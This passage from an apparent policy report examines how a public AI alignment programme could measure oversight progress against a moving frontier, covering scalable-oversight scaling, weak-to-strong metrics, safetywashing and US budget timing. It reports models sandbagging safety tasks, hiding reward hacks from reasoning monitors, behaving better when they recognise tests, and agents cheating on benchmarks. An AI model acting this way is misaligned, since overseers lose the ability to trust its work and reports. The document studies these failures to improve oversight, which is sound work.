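These estimates already assume the best number of steps for each game. Whether extra steps help depends on how much the task favours the overseer. If both slopes are 1, the general capability gap is 400 points, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general capability, direct oversight works 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps, each works 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each works 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Without the 400-point advantage, two steps succeed only 6% of the time, compared with 9% for direct oversight.

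The debate result is arguably the worst of the four, although it looks like the best. The judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On a scale from guessing to perfect judgement, 51.7% is (51.7 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 3.4% of the way. The other games' rates don't need this correction because a player who acts at random almost never wins them. The trend in debate was encouraging, because stronger judges did better while stronger debaters did not. A funder could reasonably pay for more work on debate because of that trend, but could not reasonably count 51.7% as a success.

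Backdoor Code had the most worrying slopes, since the overseen systems gained much more from general capability than the reviewers did. But stronger models did better mainly because more of their flawed programs worked, and their working programs were no more likely to get past the reviewer. That advantage should disappear when nearly every model can write working code, so a straight-line forecast may be too pessimistic for this game.

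The researchers acknowledge several limits. They simulated only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains of steps by assuming that the steps were independent. They told the models to deceive, but training them to deceive would be a more realistic test. The flaws they planted were simpler than real ones, and two debaters could in principle cooperate to fool the judge. A simulated escape is also very different from a real one.

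The estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The blog post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by the same researchers, lists models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377. That range is only 274 points, so a gap of 400 is wider than any between the listed models, all of which are now far behind the frontier. The researchers expect success to fall further at larger gaps, nearly to zero at about 1,000 points, except in debate, where it would stay near the floor of 50%.

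A drafter should therefore use this study's method but not its percentages. Nobody knows whether overseers of today's models would succeed 9% of the time or 90%, but a public programme could find out by running the same kind of contest on current models.

### Performance gap recovered

The Elo model describes a contest with a hostile system. Another measure, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), is how much of its ability a strong model shows when a weaker supervisor trains it. The superalignment team had small models label examples, often wrongly, and trained larger models on those labels. The small models stood in for people who will one day have to train systems more capable than themselves.

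Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (F − W) / (S − W)

where W is the weak supervisor's own score, S is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and F is its score after training on the weak supervisor's answers. If the supervisor scores 60, the strong model could score 90, and weak supervision gets it to 75, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. At 0%, the strong model has merely learned to copy its supervisor. At 100%, the supervisor's mistakes have cost nothing.

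Results in 2023 varied greatly by task. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks when it was trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor and a technique that rewarded it for favoring its own confident answers. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was predicting which answers people prefer, which is closer to how companies train chatbots.

By 2026, AI agents were doing this research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had a team of Claude agents try to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) for a pair of small open-weight models. The agents reached 97%, compared with 23% for human researchers after a week. The agents' best method recovered 94% on new mathematics tasks but only 47% on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement on a production Claude model. A funder who had written "PGR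 above 90%" into a contract would have had to pay for a method that had not yet been shown to help with the models people use.

PGR can also rise while the shortfall grows. In the table below, the supervisor stays the same, the strong model improves, and weak supervision recovers a larger share of a larger gap.

| | Supervisor (W) | Trained by supervisor (F) | Trained on correct answers (S) | PGR | Ability lost (S − F) |
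|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 70 | 80 | 50% | 10 |
| Second year | 60 | 84 | 100 | 60% | 16 |

When the supervisor and the strong model score almost the same, PGR's denominator is tiny and its value is mostly noise. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) applies the same formula to a different problem and avoids this by counting only tasks on which the strong model beats the weak one by at least four standard errors. A public programme should adopt a similar rule before it sees any results.

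A more basic limitation is that S requires correct answers, so nobody can calculate PGR on a task that people don't know how to check, which is the kind of task scalable oversight is for. Researchers get around this by hiding answers they already have, but they have to hope the result carries over. The strong model in these experiments also isn't trying to deceive anyone. PGR is therefore a reasonable milestone for a research team working on training methods, but it can't establish that a frontier model is under adequate oversight.

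### Whether newer models judge safety research better

Many plans for scalable oversight rely on AI overseers improving as AI does. That seems plausible for code, which an overseer can check by running it. It is less obvious for work without known correct answers, including much of alignment research, where an overseer might have to judge whether a proposed experiment would be informative.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, close to chance. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher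 than the other. Other researchers' scores matched those preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

The models scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, and Baig and colleagues found that the scores of all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

Even Fable 5's result could be partly luck. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about ten points either way. If all 19 models in the study's main comparison guessed at random, there would be a roughly 40% chance of at least one reaching 60%. This estimate is crude because it treats the models as independent and each pair as a single guess. However, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when given more computing effort per answer, and it improved by the same amount in a second version of the test, a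 pattern that luck would be unlikely to produce twice.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. Performance on this test showed no clear upward trend between late 2025 and late 2026, even though general capability rose quickly. In the Elo model, this looks like an overseer with a slope close to zero, although TASTE has no opponent whose slope could serve as a comparison.

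There are good reasons not to read too much into this. TASTE measures agreement with ten researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. Some of the models' errors also look fixable. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

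A larger test, with about 1,100 proposals, would cut the margin of error from about ten points to three. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,099 proposals drawn from papers submitted to a major conference, with reviewers' ratings of their soundness, but it covers machine learning in general rather than safety research specifically.

Models do far better at research when experiments can prove them wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight research problems, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human expert on each task with less than half the computing power, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, frontier models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months.

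The two results are compatible, and together they show why the choice of tasks matters. A programme that measures its oversight gap only on work with checkable results, because that is easier, could see the gap shrink every year while oversight of everything else did not improve.

### Writing the criterion

A usable clause has to name the tasks, say who may act as overseer, set a minimum success rate and state the yearly change it requires. One version might read:

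*At each annual review, the judge tests the permitted overseers against the most capable frontier model on every listed task. Oversight of a task is adequate if the overseers stop at least 99% of harmful attempts and wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of harmless work. It is improving if the task gap has fallen by at least 300 points since the last review. The programme meets the criterion if oversight of every task is adequate or improving.*

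Improvement and adequacy need separate verdicts because they lead to different decisions. If oversight is improving but not adequate, the researchers have earned another year's funding, but the frontier model is still outside the safety range. Once oversight is adequate, the clause no longer requires improvement, only that each new model meet the same minimum, so it becomes a hybrid criterion.

The task list should cover the kinds of work in which undetected sabotage would do the most harm, including some that nobody can check automatically. The judge should keep the test items secret and report results for each task separately. An average of 90% across five tasks could include one where overseers stop only half of all attempts, and a misaligned model would need only that task to do harm. When both sides have reached their upper plateaus on a task, it can no longer show progress, and the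 judge should replace it under the rules for rebasing a yardstick.

The test also needs a frontier model trained to attack the oversight system, which developers should supply. A model that is only instructed to misbehave may perform below its full ability, and the measured gap will then be too small.

The clause should limit overseers to people and models that a developer could realistically use for everyday supervision, and fix how much time and computing power they can use. Fable 5's twelve-point gain on TASTE came from extra effort alone, so without fixed limits a programme could shrink its gap just by giving its overseers more of both during the test.

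An AI overseer also has to be trustworthy in this job. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety version and about 16% on the capabilities version. In most of the sessions that first drew researchers' attention, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the model was acting strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that it found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly.

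An overseer that puts less effort into safety tasks is a problem, whatever the cause. A model should pass a comparison like OpenAI's before the judge allows it to serve as an overseer. The judge should also bar the frontier model under test from overseeing itself, and be wary of closely related models that may share its flaws.

The specimen's minimum success rate of 99% is only a starting point, since a model that makes 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one past such an overseer. For tasks where one successful attempt would be catastrophic, the minimum has to be much higher, or the overseer has to be backed by a second safeguard.

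The limit on false alarms is just as necessary, because an overseer could stop every attack by flagging everything. Even a fairly accurate overseer can be unusable when attacks are rare. If 100 of a model's million actions are harmful, an overseer that catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. At the specimen's limit of 0.1%, it would raise about ten.

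The required yearly change should be stated in Elo points, for the reason given above, and should be large enough for the test to detect. When overseers succeed about 24% of the time, the measured change between two reviews of 100 trials each has a margin of error of about 113 points either way. An improvement of 50 points would be too small to distinguish from noise, while one of 300 would be clear. With 1,000 trials at each review, the margin falls to about 36 points.

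Testing gets more expensive near the top of the scale. Showing with 95% confidence that overseers stop at least 99% of attempts takes 299 successes in a row, by the same arithmetic as for a run of clean model generations, and more trials if they miss any. The judge's budget should therefore grow as the programme gets closer to success.

There is little experience to show whether 300 points a year is demanding or easy. A sensible first contract would set aside a year to measure the gap on each task before fixing the number. It would also require testing last year's overseers and this year's against the same frontier model. This comparison costs little extra and is needed to tell whether a smaller gap came from better oversight or from slower frontier progress.

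## Telling research progress from movement of the frontier

At each annual review, the judge has to explain why the score has changed since last year. Researchers may have improved their methods, developers may have built stronger models, or the judge may have changed the test. Better methods are a reason to keep funding the research, and a faster-moving frontier is a reason to warn ministers. If the test changed, the score may have moved without any change in the methods or the models.

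### Two methods on two models

The judge can separate these causes by using the same test to compare last year's and this year's methods on both years' models. In this invented example, the score is the share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitoring method detects.

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's method | 80% | 55% |
| This year's method | 90% | 75% |

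The headline score falls from 80% to 75% even though the detection method improved. Last year's method would have detected only 55% of attempts by this year's stronger model, 25 points below last year's score. Research since then added 20 points, which brought the score to 75%.

The same table gives a different split if the judge starts from the old model. The new method then adds only 10 points, and switching to the new model lowers the score by 15. The 20-point gain on the new model is the better figure for a public programme, because it measures how much worse the oversight of today's model would be without the research. The two gains differ largely because they are measured in percentages, where going from 80% to 90% already halves the number of missed attempts. On the Elo scale, the new method gained 141 points on the old model and 156 on the new one.

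To run this test, the judge needs a frozen copy of last year's method, including its instructions and any AI model it uses as a monitor. Developers also have to keep last year's frontier model available, which they may not do unless the clause requires it. The false-alarm rate must be the same in all four combinations. With 100 attempts per combination, the margin of error is about 13 points either way for the 20-point gain and about 12 for the 5-point fall, so the judge could be fairly sure that research helped, but not that the headline figure had fallen. With 1,000 attempts per combination, both margins shrink to about 4 points.

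If the judge has replaced the test, last year's method and model should also take the new one. If they scored 80% on the old test and score 86% on the new one, the new test is 6 points easier for them, and the judge has to adjust for that difference when comparing scores across the two tests. A new test might also lower a programme's score by revealing a weakness that was there all along. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

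Many monitoring methods use an AI model as the monitor, so a method can improve just because a company released a better model. The judge can check this by running last year's procedure with this year's monitor. If last year's procedure and monitor detect 55% of the new model's attempts, this year's detect 75%, and last year's procedure with this year's monitor detects 67%, then the better monitor accounts for 12 of the 20 points gained and the new procedure for the other 8.

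### Safetywashing

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better safety training could explain the drop, but so could greater capability, because a more capable model can do more of the tasks without cheating.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines which safety benchmarks make it possible to present capability improvements as safety progress, the practice its title refers to. The study put models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, on a common scale. It then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in chat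 models' benchmark scores. Finally, the study ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched.

The table gives some of the results. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
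| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in oversight experiments | 78% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −31% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding bias when the question is ambiguous | −37% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
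| WMDP Biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A programme judged on TruthfulQA would have seemed to succeed each time companies trained a bigger model. Negative correlations are just as much of a problem for criteria that move with the frontier, because a programme judged on sycophancy could do excellent research and its score could still fall as models became more capable.

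These correlations do not prove that capability caused the higher scores. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case safety research would explain part of the difference. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

The study's results on calibration, a model's ability to judge how likely it is to be right, support keeping the model fixed. In language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20%. The Brier score may work well for comparing calibration techniques on one model, but across different models it mostly shows which is more accurate.

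Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to a norm of holding the model constant, because image recognition researchers drifted away from measures that controlled for capability. They recommend benchmarks that control for it by design. A funder has more leverage than a research community because it can refuse to fund work that doesn't hold the model constant. It also has a particular reason to do so, since Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing. Applicants may describe capability work as safety work to please funders.

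In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ accuracy, a widely used bias measure, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a model.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that they measured only three separate abilities. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to do worse on a test of needless refusals. A programme could therefore improve its score on harmful requests by making models refuse more of everything, so the judge should report both kinds of refusal.

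*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an even simpler way to score well. On a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of an AI agent's work are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested. The paper also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, two of its safety measures seemed strongly opposed, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. To estimate how much of a safety gain could be predicted from capability, a judge needs results from dozens of models, and few programmes will have that many at the frontier.

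Safety can still improve for reasons other than greater general capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability scaling would predict.

### Whether gains from capability should count

A better monitor catches more sabotage, whatever made it better, so a judge deciding whether the frontier lies within the safety range should count every gain, including the 12 points that came from a commercial model release. Ren and colleagues warn that higher capability also makes models more dangerous in the wrong hands, so a better safety score may not mean less risk overall.

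Whether the research is worth funding depends on what would have happened without it. If companies will solve a problem just by training larger models, public researchers should work on something else.

Subtracting every gain that rises with capability would be a mistake, though. Some of the best safety methods would use greater capability to improve safety, for example by making monitors improve as quickly as the models they watch, so their benefits would correlate strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, and want researchers to judge new techniques partly by whether they make safety improve with scale.

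The judge should therefore ask what would have happened without the method. In the example, this year's new procedure accounts for 8 points. But last year's procedure may be why a better monitor helped so much, so the judge should also keep a method from before the programme began for comparison. If that older method detects only 60% of attempts with the new monitor, against 67% for last year's procedure, then earlier research accounts for another 7 points, which a funder comparing only two consecutive years would miss.

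### How the score can mislead

The four-way comparison depends on honest inputs. The table lists five ways a programme's score can improve without better research, each with a sign the judge can look for and a remedy.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier test | Last year's method and model score higher than they did last year | Run the old and new tests side by side |
| Looser reviewers | Reviewers dismiss more alerts or miss planted cases | Plant known cases and have reviewers regrade some of last year's work |
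| Models that recognise tests | Models behave better when they mention a test | Report those runs separately and build tests from real work |
| Withheld models | Developers describe internal results well beyond those of any model the judge has tested | Require access, and assume a stronger model exists if a developer refuses |
| Slower frontier | The score rises, but the new method adds little on the new model | Require a minimum gain from research as well as a better score |

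A flattering comparison has much the same effect as an easier test. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* observes that Google's safety report switched between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison for its new model, in a way that made the new model always win. The judge should name the comparison models before anyone sees the results.

Reviewers can become less strict without meaning to. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks for its models faster than it could check them. Alerts piled up, and some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms. Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. A programme that counted confirmed alerts would have undercounted problems during the overload.

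Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to trusted cybersecurity partners, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. A judge without access would have had to use an older Gemini in place of this year's model, which would probably have made the monitoring method look better than it was.

When the frontier moves slowly, the headline detection rate can rise even if research adds little. Suppose last year's method detected 80% of the old model's attempts. The new model is barely stronger, so the same method detects 79% of its attempts, while this year's method detects 82%. The headline rises from 80% to 82%, but research added only 3 points, compared with 20 in the year when the headline fell.

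### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Models sometimes mention the test in their written reasoning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of a test changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. Recognising a test therefore seems to cause at least some of the better behaviour.

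Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, the measured rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

If next year's model has the same tendencies but suspects a test in 70% of runs, the rate falls to 4.4%. The programme would report that it had nearly halved misbehaviour, although the model's behaviour in ordinary use had not changed.

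This problem may get worse as models improve. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that evaluation awareness appears to increase with model size. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the test so often that the results were unreliable. A public judge should also be willing to record a review as inconclusive.

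Reporting the suspicious runs separately helps, but a model can recognise a test without writing about it. In the same study, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The kind of suspicion also matters, because a model may think it is being tested on keeping to a word count or on following safety guidelines. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns that the overall rate of remarks about being tested can change while the rate of safety-relevant ones does not. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

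The judge cannot correct for all this by subtracting a fixed amount, because recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

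A model's ability to recognize a test is less of a problem when testers order the model to attempt sabotage and measure how often the monitor catches the attempts, because they are not testing whether the model would choose sabotage on its own. It is still a problem if the model tries less hard than it could, because that would make the monitor look better than it is.

### Google's training on written reasoning

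A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of reward hacking. In October 2026, Google published evidence of what can happen when training directly pressures that reasoning.

Cheng reproduces figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

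A reviewer who counted only what the model wrote would have reported a 61% improvement. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones, which the monitor would have missed, roughly quadrupled from about 11 to 46.

Google studied a small run that was not part of any production model, so its figures are weak evidence of how often this happens at the frontier. The run does show that a safety measure can improve while the behaviour behind it gets worse. The judge should score what models do as well as what they write, and developers should disclose any training that put optimisation pressure on the models' reasoning. Planted attempts also help, because the judge knows how many there were and can calculate a detection rate. If a model learns to hide its intentions, the detection rate and the number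 of alerts both fall, but the drop in alerts alone would look like an improvement.

### Automated research on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

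The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks per problem but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the leading methods beat the untrained model on it for all ten problems. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents reduced problems without removing them, closing 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score in two of the sycophancy runs.

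The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. A funder that supports 60 projects and reports the most impressive one has the same problem, and should test that project again on new material before announcing the result.

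Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by chance. A public test should therefore limit how often each team can submit.

These results give only part of the comparison that a judge needs. They show that new methods work on small models, most of which could not carry out the kind of sabotage people fear from frontier systems. Chen and colleagues came closest to the frontier when they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for 60 hours of work and about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some training relevant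 to alignment, and the study did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

This is evidence that a method deserves a trial on the current frontier model, but a judge should wait for that trial before counting it as progress there. Caution is warranted because, in the weak-to-strong experiment described earlier, the Claude agents' best method gave no significant gain in a production model.

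The agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150. They note, however, that the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark. If companies can reduce well-measured failures this cheaply, public funders may achieve more by paying for work on failures that nobody can measure yet.

### Crediting the public programme

The four-way comparison shows what research achieved, but not who paid for it. Chen and colleagues, for example, work at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of California, Berkeley. A government could use their methods and see its oversight score rise without having funded any of the work.

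A judge can estimate a programme's contribution by removing the parts it paid for and testing the method again. If this year's method detects 75% of attempts, but only 69% without a publicly funded component, then 6 percentage points depend on that component. The estimate can be too low when components overlap. If two filters catch the same attacks, each will look useless when removed alone, so the judge should also remove them together.

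Even when a component clearly helps, public money may only have made it arrive a little sooner. If a company would have published the same idea two months later, the programme gained two months. That could still be valuable when time horizons double every 3.6 months, but it is a smaller achievement than finding a method that nobody else was looking for. Independent researchers can give a rough range for how much later the idea would have appeared without the programme, and the judge should publish that range instead of a single figure.

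Credit for a jointly funded gain cannot be divided exactly among the funders. The Alignment Project's partners include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and a grantee may use public money for salaries and a company's computers for experiments. Dividing the 6 points by each partner's spending would give false precision, because the project might have failed without either contribution. The programme can fairly say that it helped produce the gain, provided it names the other funders and does not add the same 6 points to a total that they also claim.

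## Fitting a moving target into annual budgets

By the time an annual review can show a government what its alignment research achieved last year, officials have largely settled the coming year's budget. In the United States, they start work on a budget about two and a half years before the end of the fiscal year it covers. Anyone who wants Congress to fund research judged against a moving target has to fit the target into that process.

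### How a US research programme gets its money

The American government's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. Agencies started planning for fiscal 2027 in about April 2025. They normally submit their requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that September, under OMB's instructions to agencies, Circular A-11. OMB revises the requests over the autumn, and the president then sends Congress a combined budget. It is due by law on the first Monday in February but is often late. The National Science Foundation's request for fiscal 2027 dates from April 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

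Congress then decides separately whether to authorise a programme and whether to fund it. An authorisation sets up the programme in law and may say how much Congress can give it, but it provides no money. An appropriation is legal permission to spend a stated sum for a particular purpose within a set period. House and Senate committees draft the appropriation bills and explain in longer documents what they want agencies to do with the money.

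The House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), the House bill that also funds NASA and the National Science Foundation, dates from 15 May. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. In the meantime, a stopgap law keeps agencies at their existing funding levels until 11 December (ExecutiveGov, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*).

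The period of availability is the time an agency has to commit its money by signing contracts or awarding grants. It varies widely in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026). The $50 million for the Minority Business Development Agency has no stated period, so under the usual rule the agency would have to commit it by 30 September 2027. The $119.5 million for economic statistics would last until September 2028, and $94 million of the Bureau of Industry and Security's $414 million would have no time limit. An alignment programme with one-year money would have about nine months to invite proposals, review them and award grants if its budget passed in mid-December.

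The size of the appropriation is also hard to predict. For fiscal 2027, the president asked for about $3.96 billion for the National Science Foundation, the House committee proposed $7 billion, and the Senate committee proposed about $8.83 billion. Researchers couldn't have planned a budget around those figures even if they had known exactly how fast AI would develop.

### Whether the law allows a moving performance goal

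The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which governs how federal agencies plan and report their performance, requires them to publish goals for the current and next fiscal year in an "objective, quantifiable, and measurable" form. A goal must be a target that people can compare with actual results, and the act expressly allows a standard, a value or a rate. Circular A-11 contains instructions for agencies on how to comply.

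A frontier-relative goal could meet this requirement, for example "On 30 September 2028, the safety range will be no more than three months behind the frontier, as judged by a named panel on a named yardstick." Unlike "Alignment research will keep pace with AI", this goal has a number, a date and a way to check the result.

The act does not require an agency to control everything that affects its results. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets targets for how long applicants wait for an examiner's first response, even though it can't control how many applications arrive. Those targets also measure, in months, how far the office lags behind a changing workload. But the patent office collects a fee with each application, so its income tends to rise with its workload, while an alignment programme gets no fee when a company trains a stronger model.

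If an agency can't express a goal in measurable form, the OMB may allow it to describe a minimally effective programme and a successful one instead, precisely enough for an independent person to determine whether the results match. This would suit a criterion that depends on expert judgement. In a successful year, the panel might accept a full safety case for every new frontier model before the model is widely used. In a minimally effective year, it might reject some cases but identify the research that would fix them. The act also lets an agency explain why it cannot state a goal, but that would give an auditor little to check.

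No agency appears to have tried a goal tied to the AI frontier, so this reading of the law is untested. A small programme might never have to test it, because agencies can group minor activities together in their performance plans. Congress can still ask about results directly. For example, in its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, the Senate Appropriations Committee tells those departments to brief it on their strategic goals within 45 days of the bill becoming law.

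### Thirty months at the current pace

If time horizons double every d months, the frontier grows in m months by a factor of

2^(m/d).

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the growth factor over the 30 months from the start of planning to the end of the fiscal year is 2^(30/3.6), or about 320. The table shows the same calculation for later steps in the fiscal 2027 budget, and for a doubling time of six months.

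| Step | Date | Months until 30 September 2027 | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies start planning | April 2025 | 30 | 320-fold | 32-fold |
| Agencies send requests to the OMB | September 2025 | 24 | 100-fold | 16-fold |
| President's request | April 2026 | 18 | 32-fold | 8-fold |
| House committee's bill | May 2026 | 16.5 | 24-fold | 7-fold |
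| Senate committee's text | November 2026 | 10.6 | 8-fold | 3-fold |

This calculation only shows what follows if the doubling time stays constant. Nobody knows whether it will hold until September 2027, and small changes in it make a large difference over 30 months. It has not held exactly so far. METR's figures rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, while steady doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 47 hours. The comparison is rough because METR moved to harder tasks in between.

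Even if the factor of 320 is wrong and the slower pace holds, the budget pays for research on models far more capable than any the planners had seen. A fixed goal written in April 2025 for models with an eight-hour time horizon would have been out of date by November 2026, while "no more than three months behind the frontier" would have kept its meaning. The difficulty with the second goal is deciding how much money to budget for it.

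### CAISI and the missing estimate

The US government's AI testing office shows how hard that sum is to choose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* explains that it began as the AI Safety Institute and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has mainly tested models under all three names. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and evaluations of foreign models among its responsibilities. Its workload, like the Alignment Project's, grows as new frontier models arrive, though its focus on testing means it isn't an American equivalent of that project.

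The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure was a maximum, as Federal Budget IQ quotes that year's agreement as providing "up to" $10 million. Transformer puts the centre's actual funding for that year at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. That fund has prioritised full repayment since May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, so the centre may have to repay the loan from later budgets.

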